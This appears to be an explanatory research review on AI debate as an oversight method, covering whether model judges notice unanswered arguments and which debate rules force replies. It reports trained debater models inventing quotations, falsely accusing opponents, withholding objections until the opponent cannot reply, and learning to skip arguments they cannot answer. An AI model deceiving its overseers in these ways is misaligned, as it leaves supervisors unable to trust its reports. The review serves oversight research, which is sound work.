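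de Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, did ask about replies. They collected 51 debates, 38 of them between a person and a model and the rest between two models. Five professional annotators and four models then assessed each argument. One question was whether the speaker had addressed the counterarguments. The possible answers were 0 for none of them, 1 for some, and 2 for all of them or if there had been none to address.

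Weighted kappa, a version of kappa that gives more credit for near misses, measured how well each model agreed with the annotators. On this question, the best model, GPT-4o with an automatically improved prompt, scored 0.34, and the worst, Phi-3.5, scored 0.0. The annotators' agreement with each other averaged 0.86 across this question and six others.

Kappa matters here because a model can often agree with people without detecting any missing replies. If annotators decide in 80% of cases that a speaker addressed everything, a model that always gives that answer will agree with them 80% of the time but have a kappa of 0. In De Wynter and Yuan's data, models similarly tended to settle on one label, usually the most common.

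A low kappa doesn't show how many missing replies a model overlooked. The models first had to pick out the arguments in each turn, and they often left out ones the annotators had counted. That would reduce agreement even if the models could recognize a missing reply. The top answer also combined "addressed everything" with "had nothing to address," so some disagreements may have been about whether a counterargument existed.

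The models' verdicts didn't always follow from their own assessments, either. De Wynter and Yuan added up the points each judge gave to each side's arguments and checked whether the side with more points also won. That side won in 73% of the human verdicts and an average of 55% of the models'. So even if a model correctly marks B down for ignoring the rollback, that may not affect which answer the model picks.

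de Wynter and Yuan conclude that models can argue persuasively without understanding the debate. Their evidence for persuasion includes a test in which 15 people listened to recordings of the debates. Listeners who didn't know that a model was involved reported changing their position 62% of the time, compared with about 34% for those who knew. But GPT-4 Turbo and, in some debates, GPT-4 or ChatGPT did the arguing, while GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Phi-3.5 did the assessing. The study therefore doesn't show that any single model was good at one and bad at the other. All of these models are also well behind current ones, and 51 debates are a small sample.

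Nobody appears to have deleted a single reply from a debate transcript and tested whether a model judge notices. The closest experiment, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), compared full debates with opening statements alone, so it removed all the rebuttals at once.

Researchers could give model judges the deletion test proposed earlier for people, using three altered versions of B's turn instead of one:

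- B gives no answer to the rollback argument.
- B mentions the rollback but gives no reason to discount it.
- B answers the rollback argument without naming it.

A good judge would report a missing reply in the first two versions but not in the third or the original. A judge that only looks for the word "rollback" would get the second and third wrong. Researchers would have to check the deletions carefully. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, 55 of 126 attempts failed, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally. An answer to the rollback argument could likewise remain, for instance in B's remark about traffic two turns earlier.

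## How much replies change the verdict

A missing reply affects the outcome only if the reply would have changed the judge's verdict. If B's best answer to the rollback argument would not have changed it, B's silence did no harm, whether or not the judge noticed. Researchers have tested this indirectly by adding or removing whole rounds of replies.

### Debates without rebuttals

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, a model called the proposer wrote a solution to a problem. The critic, a copy of the same model, then said whether the solution was correct and gave reasons. It was free to agree with the proposer. After two rounds of rebuttals from both, a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. This judge saw the problem and the solution as well as the arguments, so it could check the work itself. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles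 from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from example grids.

In a shorter version, the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first message. Two other versions had no critic. In one, the judge saw the solution and the proposer's defense of it, and in the other, only the solution. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added competition mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an update on the same project. Their measure, macro-F1, is the average of the judge's F1 scores on correct and incorrect solutions. Guessing gives about 0.5.

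| Task | Debater and judge | Critique and rebuttals | Critique only | Defense, no critic | Solution alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
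| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Math | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

Rebuttals changed the score by less than two points in seven of the eight rows, sometimes up and sometimes down, and lowered it by five points in the last row. Judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time on the puzzles and on code with the larger Qwen pair. In those three rows, the critic's first message had a much larger effect, raising the score by 14 to 18 points over the solution alone.

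The critic's first message is already a reply, since the critic had read the solution before writing it. So the first reply made a large difference, and later ones made almost none. The experiment deleted the proposer's answer to the critic and everything after it. In the outage debate, the equivalent would be deleting whatever A might say to defend the engineer's memory. B's missing answer about the rollback is closer to a missing critique.

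The 94% to 99% figure also includes problems on which the critic endorsed the solution, which left little to rebut. The researchers also removed both sides' rebuttals together. If the proposer's defense and the critic's response cancel each other out, removing only one might change the verdict even though removing both does not. Selective rebuttal is one-sided because A's argument stays in the transcript without B's answer.

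Debate's advantage over consultancy is misleading in one case, the gpt-oss judge on mathematics. The judge scored 0.750 with the solution alone, 0.682 after hearing only the proposer's defense, and 0.746 after a full debate. Debate beat consultancy because the defense alone lowered the judge's score, but debate did no better than the solution alone.

### Judges that summarized the critic

On code, the critic did nothing for the gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B judges. To find out why, the researchers reviewed samples of the judges' explanations. Among correct verdicts, they recorded how often the judge had worked through the problem itself instead of repeating what the debaters wrote:

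| Judge, on code | Defense, no critic | Solution alone | Critique and rebuttals | Critique only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 94% | 98% | 97% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 67% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 61% | 53% | 25% |

When the transcript included a critic, the two weaker judges mostly stopped checking and instead summarized the critic's opinion. They checked more often when they also saw rebuttals, perhaps because an open disagreement is harder to summarize, but their scores barely changed.

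Checking the critics' claims would not necessarily have helped the judges in these two pairs, because the critics were no better than the judges at telling correct code from incorrect code. In all three pairs that gained from debate on code or puzzles, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge also checked the critic's claims. With only five pairs, the researchers couldn't separate the effects of these two conditions.

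The stronger judges may have deferred to the critic too. Elasky and colleagues found that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which explains some of the drop, but the researchers suspect that much of debate's benefit came from judges accepting a better-informed critic's claims without checking them. The checking rates don't rule this out because they cover only correct verdicts. A judge that defers in this way will also miss whatever the critic left out.

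### When an extra turn helps

Kenton and colleagues reached a different result in their August 2026 study of training on competition mathematics. They compared versions with one, two and three turns. A solver gave a solution in the first turn, a critic attacked it in the second, and the solver answered the critic in the third. The same model played solver and critic and kept learning throughout, while the judge stayed fixed.

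For this comparison, they deliberately weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to under fifty words. It could no longer solve most problems by itself and had to depend on the debate. During training, its verdicts stayed most accurate with three turns and least accurate with one, and the solver's accuracy followed the same order. Training with the weakened judge and three turns produced a solver nearly as accurate as training with the standard judge and two. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, the third turn gave no advantage.

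The standard judge's results agree with those from May, when capable judges that could check a solution also gained nothing from rebuttals. Such judges need less help from the debaters. When the May researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, debate's advantage over consultancy on code fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the larger judge did much better without a critic.

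Training probably explains much of the remaining difference. Nobody had trained the May critics to win. They mostly erred by endorsing wrong solutions and seldom invented objections, so the proposer had few false accusations to correct. In August, the critic learned to bluff against the weakened judge by making up quotations from the solver and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. A third turn let the solver deny these claims, and the judge could compare the alleged quotations with the solution.

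The rebuttal turn didn't make the debaters more honest. The critic still bluffed, and the solver filled its rebuttals with capital letters and accusations. But the judge's short responses began to address the mathematical details. This explanation fits both studies, though neither tested it. Rebuttals also don't help every weak judge, since they didn't help Qwen3-4B. One way to test the explanation would be to show the May judges transcripts from a critic trained to win, with and without the solver's answer.

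Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) found that the effect of a rebuttal also depends on the task. The researchers imitated training by sampling many solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and favoring those a weaker judge scored highest. The judge had to give its verdict in a single token, so it couldn't work through the problem, much like Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge. Adding a rebuttal turn made the selected solutions more accurate on programming problems and puzzles. On formal proofs in the language Lean, it made them less accurate, even though the judge accepted more of them. The study covered only 28 questions.

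More replies can also confuse a judge. In *MADRAG* (2026), one model argues for an essay's merits and another challenges the argument before a judge grades the essay. A second round of debate sharply reduced the accuracy of the grades. The researchers suspect that longer debates drift off topic and accumulate contradictions. Khan and colleagues' AI judges also gained nothing from debates longer than two rounds.

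### People and models before and after a debate

Whole debates can change verdicts considerably, at least among people. Carro and colleagues reported in October 2026 that accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is consistent with 38 of 92 human judges being right before the debate and 53 afterwards.

To control for what people already believed, the researchers wrote a true and a false general belief about each of ten topics and balanced the two among the judges. One pair was that supersonic airliners once flew or that they never existed. Each judge then chose between two more specific statements, such as that US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing supersonic market or that it only funded exploratory research. The judge rated their confidence, read a debate about the same two statements and chose again. The debaters didn't know what the judge believed.

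Without a judge's first answer, nobody could tell whether the judge learned something from the debate or already knew it. Each group needs a balance of judges who start out right and wrong, because debate can only mislead the former and correct the latter. Including both shows which happens more often.

The models' results were mixed. These are the figures for judges that received no instructions about what to believe:

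| Model judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall are statistically significant. Most of these models already had the right answers, so they had few mistakes to correct, whereas the people started below chance. That makes the contrast between people and models less striking, but it doesn't explain why Gemma got so much worse.

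To create more mistakes, Carro and colleagues also told some model judges to hold the false general belief. Among these judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. But a model that keeps defending a false belief may be following its instructions, which is different from a person failing to change their mind.

None of these before-and-after figures separates the effect of the replies from that of the opening arguments.

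### What training to win rewards

A debater in training earns more by replying to an argument only if the reply makes it more likely to win. Suppose that B has no good answer to the rollback argument. If B skips it and the judge doesn't notice, B wins half the time. If the judge does notice, B wins 20% of the time. A weak answer would use up words and draw attention to the rollback, so B would win 40% of the time. If the judge notices the omission with probability q, then by skipping the argument B wins with probability

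0.5(1 − q) + 0.2q = 0.5 − 0.3q

which is better than 40% whenever q is below one third. With a judge who never notices, the omission costs B nothing. Many judges may be below that threshold, given how often models overlooked omissions in clinical notes.

Training typically samples several versions of a turn, compares their rewards and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If versions that skip the rollback win slightly more often, B will gradually learn to skip it without having to plan it. The same process would teach B to give a strong answer when it has one, because that would win more often than silence. So the incentive to omit applies mainly to arguments that B can't answer well, which are often the ones the judge most needs to consider.

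The scoring rule can remove the incentive to reply. Elasky and colleagues abandoned an early format in which two debaters each proposed a solution. The debaters were judged only on the quality of their own answers, so they had no reason to engage with each other.

Rewards can strongly shape replies. Kenton and colleagues usually prompted their critic to confirm correct solutions, or else to name the single error that made the answer wrong and ignore minor issues. But they rewarded the critic more whenever the judge rejected the solution, even a correct one. Early in training the critic often conceded that the solver was right, but by the end it rarely did.

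Attacking a side issue seems to gain a critic little when the judge does its own checking. In one debate, the solver correctly found that x must be 64 or 1/4, and checked both values. The critic ignored the checks and complained that the solver had been inconsistent about the special case x = 1, which the solver had rightly excluded. The judge worked through the algebra and ruled for the solver. The critic's other quibbles, about ambiguous wording in the problem, won some of the judge's eight votes but seldom a majority.

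### Unable to reply or better off not replying

A debater may leave an argument unanswered because it can't produce a relevant reply, or because it learned in training that silence wins more often. More capable models should largely fix the first problem, but they might make the second worse, since a better debater can also learn more about what its judge overlooks.

In 2023, debating models seem to have left arguments unanswered mainly because they weren't able to answer them. Anthropic's debate update from that fall says that models in earlier attempts failed to engage with their opponents and generally weren't coherent enough for several rounds. The company's researchers therefore took replies out of the protocol. Each debater, a version of Claude 2, wrote one statement without seeing the other's and tried to rebut the most obvious objections in advance. The update doesn't say how the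 researchers diagnosed the failures, but the models were generally incoherent, so they probably weren't ignoring arguments as a learned tactic.

A year later, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to win two-turn debates about short stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts. To measure what replies contributed, they compared debate with several kinds of consultancy:

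| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, arguing for either answer | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants side by side, neither seeing the other's case | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Judges were nine points more accurate with debate than with a single consultant. Seven of those points remained when the judge saw both cases but neither side could reply. The other two may not come from replies, because the consultants were trained differently. Judges were as accurate after one-turn debates, which had no replies, as after two-turn debates.

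Arnesen and colleagues concluded that either the debaters weren't refuting each other in any meaningful way or the judge didn't benefit from reading the refutations. Their sample transcript doesn't show which is true. The debaters disagree about why a family in a story is traveling through space, and each begins their second speech by accusing the other of misinterpreting a quotation. They are replying to each other, but a judge who hasn't read the story can't easily tell which accusation is fair.

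The debaters learned what the judge rewarded. Over the course of training, the number of words they quoted from the story rose by 96%, and judge accuracy rose by four points. This fits the idea that training reinforces whatever wins debates, but it doesn't show that the debaters learned to skip hard arguments. They may have replied as often as before while adding more evidence.

The best evidence of a learned choice comes from Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*. They trained a Qwen model as both solver and critic on mathematics problems, with a smaller Llama model as the judge. In the two-turn version, the critic learned to condemn every solution harshly. In the four-turn version, the solver could answer the critique, but the critic spoke last. The critic learned to begin by writing that the solution appeared correct, and to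 call it incorrect only in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

The critic could have attacked sooner, since the same kind of model attacked immediately when it had only one turn. The delay also worked, as the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Wells and colleagues think this happened because the critic spoke last and nothing rewarded honesty. Their published curves show only one training run per version, but the same pattern appeared, more slowly, with a stronger judge.

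In Kenton and colleagues' three-turn debates, the solver had the last word and could answer everything the critic wrote. In Wells and colleagues' four-turn debates, the critic conceded early, which left the solver nothing to answer in its rebuttal turn. An extra turn may therefore help or hurt, depending on who speaks last.

In the Wells study, the critic model learned to withhold its own objections, most of them spurious. This is close to selective rebuttal, but the critic was not avoiding the solver's strongest argument. None of these training studies reports how often debaters left strong arguments unanswered before and after training, so it is still unknown whether training to win teaches them to do this.

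Another experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests why a capable debater might stop replying. They used an answer key to train the critic separately. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions as correct or incorrect, it learned reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, possibly because the judge was inconsistent or hard to persuade. A debater could likewise have a good reply to an argument but get little reward for giving it.

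To separate the two causes, researchers could prompt a trained debater, outside the debate, for its best answer to each argument it skipped. If the answers are poor, the debater probably couldn't have replied well. If they are good, it left out replies it could have given. Repeating this with the model from before training, using the same transcripts and word limit, would show whether training had made such omissions more common.

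## Debate rules that force an answer to each objection

Training may teach debaters to skip arguments they can't answer well, and many judges won't notice. Better rules could make debaters respond anyway. Researchers at OpenAI designed such rules in 2019, after watching dishonest debaters avoid difficult questions.

### Free-form debates at OpenAI

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates about physics puzzles. In one puzzle, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. People played both the honest and the dishonest debater. At first, they took turns writing up to 350 characters each in a largely unstructured format, and workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk judged the debates. The team then switched to better judges, who could question the debaters.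 The method still didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on a debate.

The dishonest debater could often ignore a question, pretend to misunderstand it or call it too vague to answer. Judges had trouble tracking which objections and questions the debaters had dealt with. Both sides often repeated slightly different versions of their most compelling point instead of narrowing the dispute.

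In an exchange about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. Instead of answering, the dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant and whether the overall density stayed constant, and in the same message asked the honest debater to explain why two cases with different densities had the same answer. Barnes and colleagues say the dishonest debater was stalling and trying to take control of the debate. But the message stayed on topic and looked like a reasonable request for clarification. A judge can't simply penalize such requests, because honest debaters need to make them too.

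The dishonest debater could also divide the problem in a misleading way and then make claims that were individually true. An honest debater who could only attack this argument seemed to do worse than one who could present a positive case.

More careful reading wouldn't fully solve these problems. Barnes told AXRP podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that if two physicists accuse each other of a mistake, a listener who doesn't understand physics can't tell which accusation to look into. The debaters do know, so she wanted rules that used their knowledge.

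### Conceding or challenging every objection

The team's new rules divide a debate into rounds, each of which has several steps:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. It consists of a main claim and two to four supporting claims, in at most 250 characters.
2. Both then object to the other's argument, again at the same time. They can attack particular claims or the way the claims fit together, and can make as many objections as fit into 250 characters.
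3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection. A conceded objection becomes part of the debater's own argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of a new round, and whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.
5. The debate ends when no challenged objections remain or when it reaches a preset number of rounds. The judge decides who won the last round and reads earlier ones only for context.

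If the debate ends early because the debaters conceded every objection, the judge is also instructed to assume that each conceded objection was probably right and that nobody had an obvious, convincing objection to any of the remaining claims. The judge should assume that at least one debater is completely honest, and can therefore accept anything both debaters agree on.

The outage debate might begin like this:

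| Step | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | The change caused the outage. Rolling it back ended the outage; it began minutes after the change; an engineer recalls a similar fault. | The change did not cause the outage. Traffic was at its peak; peaks have caused outages before. |
| Objection | Heavy traffic doesn't explain why the rollback ended the outage. | The engineer's memory is vague and undated. |
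| Response | Concedes | Must concede or challenge |

B can no longer just deny A's answer, since B needs at least two supporting claims. B still doesn't have to object to A's claim about the rollback, but A has also used the rollback as an objection to B's explanation, and B has to respond to that objection. If B concedes it, B's argument includes the admission that heavy traffic doesn't explain the recovery. If B challenges it and the next round is about this objection, B has to defend the challenge with at least two claims about the rollback.

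A should concede the point about the engineer. Using the earlier likelihood ratios, conceding lowers the odds for A's answer only from 60:1 to 40:1. If A challenged the point, the next round might be only about the engineer's memory, and A could lose the debate over its least important reason.

The rules also make it harder to overwhelm an opponent with arguments. A can make at most four supporting claims, and B can object to one of them in a few words, such as "Traffic fell at the same moment." B has to give reasons only if that objection becomes the subject of a new round.

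The rules require a response to nearly every objection, but a reasoned answer to only one per round. A challenge can consist of the single word "challenge," which gives the judge no reason to reject the objection. If B challenges three objections, only one gets a new round, and B never has to explain what was wrong with the other two. Once the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds, nobody responds to the last objections.

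A full round can be up to 1,000 characters long, so four rounds can total 4,000 characters, or roughly 650 words. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. It developed the rules mainly by testing them internally, and Barnes and colleagues give no accuracy figures for them.

### Who chooses the objection

Someone has to decide which challenged objection the next round will address. The team didn't settle on a rule for this and let the dishonest debater choose in the meantime. If debate worked even then, it should work under any better method.

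If all of an honest debater's objections are right and it concedes every correct objection from its opponent, it will be on the correct side of whichever dispute the opponent picks. But one careless objection could lose it the debate. Suppose A objects to B's account by citing the rollback and also makes a doubtful claim about past traffic peaks. B can challenge both objections and choose the traffic peaks for the next round. This closely resembles selective rebuttal, because B again gets to argue about A's weakest point and avoid the rollback. A would be safer raising only the rollback.

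The judge could choose instead, but would be guessing. Barnes told Filan about a better solution, in which either debater can give up a small part of their score to choose. Suppose a win is worth 100 points and each choice deducts 5. An honest debater who needs four choices to reach an obvious flaw ends with 80 points. A dishonest debater who uses four choices to search an honest argument finds no flaw and ends with −20. Without the deduction, a dishonest debater could force a draw by repeatedly steering the debate toward obscure questions that nobody can settle.

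The fee helps an honest debater only if they know where the flaw is. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument would pay the fee repeatedly and probably not find the flaw.

Barnes and colleagues also doubt their instruction that judges should assume a conceded objection is probably right. Suppose an honest debater has a 90% chance of winning after conceding an objection, and an 80% chance of convincing the judge that the objection is wrong. Challenging it could stake the whole debate on the 80% chance, so the debater does better to concede, even though the objection is probably wrong. The judge will then assume it was probably right. The correct inference depends on how debaters decide what to concede, which depends on what they expect the judge to infer.

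Even a correctly judged transcript may not be convincing by itself. Barnes explained to Filan that the judge has to assume every unchallenged claim was right. The rules therefore build in the inference from silence discussed earlier and its assumptions about the opponent.

### Ambiguous claims and cross-examination

A debater can respond to every objection and still avoid the issue by changing what a claim means. In another debate about the iceberg, the dishonest debater said that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and "its displacement increases, so the water spills over." Here "its" could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and air together. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but this doesn't show that the water spills over. An increase in the displacement of the ice and air together would make the water spill over, but that displacement doesn't increase.

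The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the current objection. An honest opponent could point this out, but a clear explanation takes up much of a 250-character limit, and the judge has to compare statements from different parts of the debate. Barnes and colleagues found that pointing it out didn't work reliably.

The researchers therefore added cross-examination, which uses saved copies of an AI model. A debater asks about something the opponent wrote earlier, and a copy of the opponent saved just after it wrote that statement answers. The question and answer can each be up to 200 characters. The debater can ask roughly ten questions and then show the judge one exchange in place of an argument.

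The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so it can't tell which meaning of "the iceberg" will be convenient. If it consistently says that it meant only the ice, the honest debater can attack the step from displacement to spilling. If it consistently includes the air, the honest debater can attack the claim that displacement increases. If it varies its answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. A copy that chose between the two meanings at random would give the same answer ten times in a row with a probability of only

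2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/512

or about 0.2%.

An opponent who can choose which of ten answers to show the judge could also hurt an honest debater who occasionally expresses something badly. If 5% of the debater's answers are misleading, the chance that at least one of the ten is misleading is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Requiring the judge to see all ten answers, or a count of them, would reduce this risk but give the judge more to read.

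Cross-examination can also get a debater to address an objection it has ignored. In the outage debate, A could pick B's statement that the change wasn't the cause and ask, "Do you accept that rolling the change back ended the outage?" B's copy has to say yes, say no or visibly avoid the question. The exchange adds at most 400 characters to what the judge reads, and unused questions add nothing.

In theory, given perfect play, this extends the problems that a judge can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and is probably larger. In practice, Barnes and colleagues say only that it looked promising in several examples.

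The team still worried about evasive answers. When asked about the iceberg, the copy could reply that neither meaning is quite right. The honest debater can rephrase the question and eventually show the judge that the opponent is being unhelpful. If the copy won't commit to a claim, the dishonest debater also shouldn't be able to rely on it later. But a sufficiently vague debater might never say anything specific enough to refute. They thought that combining evasion with some inconsistency might defeat the rule.

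Training could also be unstable. A debater has a reason to be unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of the same model, while staying consistent with its own saved copies. Barnes and colleagues suspected that this game has no equilibrium, which would be a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing its own.

The rule is also awkward to test with people because nobody can copy a human debater. One proposal was to give each debater a partner who waits outside the room, later reads the debate only up to the relevant statement, and then answers the question. The team hadn't tried this.

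Having the judge ask the questions instead of the opposing debater would be simpler, but it may not work as well. When Khan and colleagues let AI judges question the debaters, none of the judges became more accurate. A judge may not know which question would expose a problem, while the opposing debater often does.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol removes the choice of what to rebut. Only one side, the prover, makes arguments. The prover answers the question and breaks the answer into subclaims. The other side, the estimator, must give a probability for every subclaim.

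A round has four steps:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. The prover lists subclaims that would settle the current claim.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. The prover chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

In the last round, human judgment settles a claim simple enough to check directly. The prover's reward in each round is

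weight × call × (outcome − estimate)

where the call is +1 for "too low," −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right." The outcome is 1 if the current claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. Until the last round, a random draw based on the estimator's own probabilities decides which subclaims count as true. The weight grows from round to round, and the estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if its answer agrees with the estimator's first estimate, which gives it a reason to answer correctly.

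Suppose the claim is that the change caused the outage by exhausting the servers' memory. The estimator gives it 20%, and the prover calls this too low. The prover then lists the three linked premises from the earlier example, and the estimator gives them 95%, 90% and 50%, treating them as independent. Together these imply that the claim is about 43% likely, which contradicts the estimator's first estimate, and the prover gains 0.43 − 0.20 = 0.23 on average, before weighting. If the prover knows that the servers did run out of memory, it can choose the third premise for the next round and call 50% too low as well.

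An estimator can't protect itself by ignoring the strongest point, because if it gives the rollback an unreasonably low probability, the prover can choose the rollback and collect a reward. In the OpenAI rules, the worst case was a dishonest debater who chose which objection to pursue. Here, the prover always chooses, but a dishonest prover gains only if it finds a wrong probability and knows whether it is too high or too low.

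This also helps with obfuscated arguments. Suppose one of four subclaims is false and nobody can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 75% chance of being true. It also gives probabilities for combinations of subclaims, so it can assign zero probability to all four being true and reject the conclusion. The prover gains little because it can't reliably say which of the four estimates is too high or too low, so the estimator wins without locating the flaw.

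The disadvantage is that an estimator can also defeat a sound argument by expressing a little doubt about many subclaims. The protocol therefore works for an honest prover only if its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. With three linked premises, ρ is 3, since a 10% chance of error in each could add up to 30%. In the earlier example of 99 papers, ρ is about 4 if the debater claims support from 66, but 50 if it claims support from only 50.

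When an honest prover has only unstable arguments, it loses even if its answer is right. Buhl and colleagues describe this as the protocol returning no answer, so they say instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. The first version of the proof defined stability incorrectly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a correction in July 2026 with three new coauthors, who had found and fixed the error.

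The judge has very little to read, because the final question concerns one narrow claim. The models have to do most of the work. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds. For three rounds, that is on the order of 64 debates if ρ is 4, and 125,000 if ρ is 50. The proof's limit on the estimator's computation also contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims but more than a billion for ten, so the prover can list only a few per round.

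Such a debate would be little help to someone who wants to understand the dispute. Under the definition used here, a probability isn't a reply, because it includes no reason. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol lacks the original structure of arguments and counterarguments, and hope later work can combine the protocol with that structure. Their guarantee concerns average rewards in training, so it doesn't mean the judge can identify the right answer in every debate. They leave experiments with language models to future research.

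### Letting both sides look for the answer

Another way to discourage omissions is to stop rewarding them. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tell two models to find the right answer together instead of defending fixed positions. For up to five turns, or until they agree, each model reads the other's answer and reasoning. It must then list every specific conflict between them, say which side has the stronger argument on each, and either keep its answer or adopt the other one.

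They tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions about which two models had initially disagreed, with one of them right. Small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, served as judges:

| What the judge saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A five-round debate | 49.2% |
| Each model's arguments, written independently | 57.0% |
| The result of joint resolution | 62.1% |

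Joint resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of judge, question set and pair of models. Debate did worse than independent arguments, which contained no replies, so these judges may have found the replies more confusing than helpful.

The benefit depended on how strong the judge was. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, Jiang and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as a judge and ranked the three judges by how well they answered unaided. The weakest judges scored an average of 6.3 points higher with joint resolution than with debate, but the stronger ones scored 3.7 and 2.8 points lower. The researchers suggest that stronger judges can learn something from an open conflict, which joint resolution usually removes before the judge sees it.

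The judge had little left to decide because the models agreed on at least 96% of the questions. GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. When both models had settled on a wrong answer, which the researchers call an agreement trap, this judge almost never corrected it. Always trusting the better model of each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than joint resolution, though a supervisor might not know in advance which model is better.

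Jiang and colleagues also selected questions so that each model was initially right about half the time. Joint resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations, so its advantage doesn't depend on one model being better. But on the hardest questions, from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 led the judges to the right answer only about 35% of the time.

The instruction to list every conflict resembles the rule that debaters must concede or challenge every objection, but nothing enforces the instruction. A model can leave a conflict off its list, and the judge's prompt template includes each side's latest answer and reasoning but not the list. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. A model that had learned to hide the rollback could also do so here, and its partner would have to notice.

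Each turn is also fairly long, with four to six steps of reasoning plus the conflicts. The judge can skip most of this and read the two final positions, which usually contain the same answer.

### Turn order and the last round

An opponent with enough turns can sometimes expose an omission without special rules. In one of Jiang and colleagues' sample debates, the question was which intermediate result helps make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once. One debater defended 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. The other defended 6 but never gave a complete equation that used it. The first debater pointed this out in four successive rounds, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave it as a main reason for the verdict. This was an easy case, since anyone can check the arithmetic. It also took five rounds of up to 150 words per side, or as many as 1,500 words in total.

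How many rounds this takes depends on whether the debaters take turns or write simultaneously. Suppose A speaks first:

| Event | Taking turns | Simultaneous |
|---|---|---|
| A raises the rollback | Round 1 | Round 1 |
| B has a chance to answer but doesn't | Round 1 | Round 2 |
| A points out the missing reply | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| B answers | Round 2 | Round 4 |
| A tests B's answer | Round 3 | Round 5 |

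At 100 words a turn, that is 600 words if the debaters take turns and 1,000 if they write simultaneously. In a three-round simultaneous debate, A can point out the missing reply only in the final round, when B can no longer respond, so the judge can't tell whether B had an answer.

Taking turns also leaves only one speech beyond reply instead of two, but then one side gets the whole advantage.

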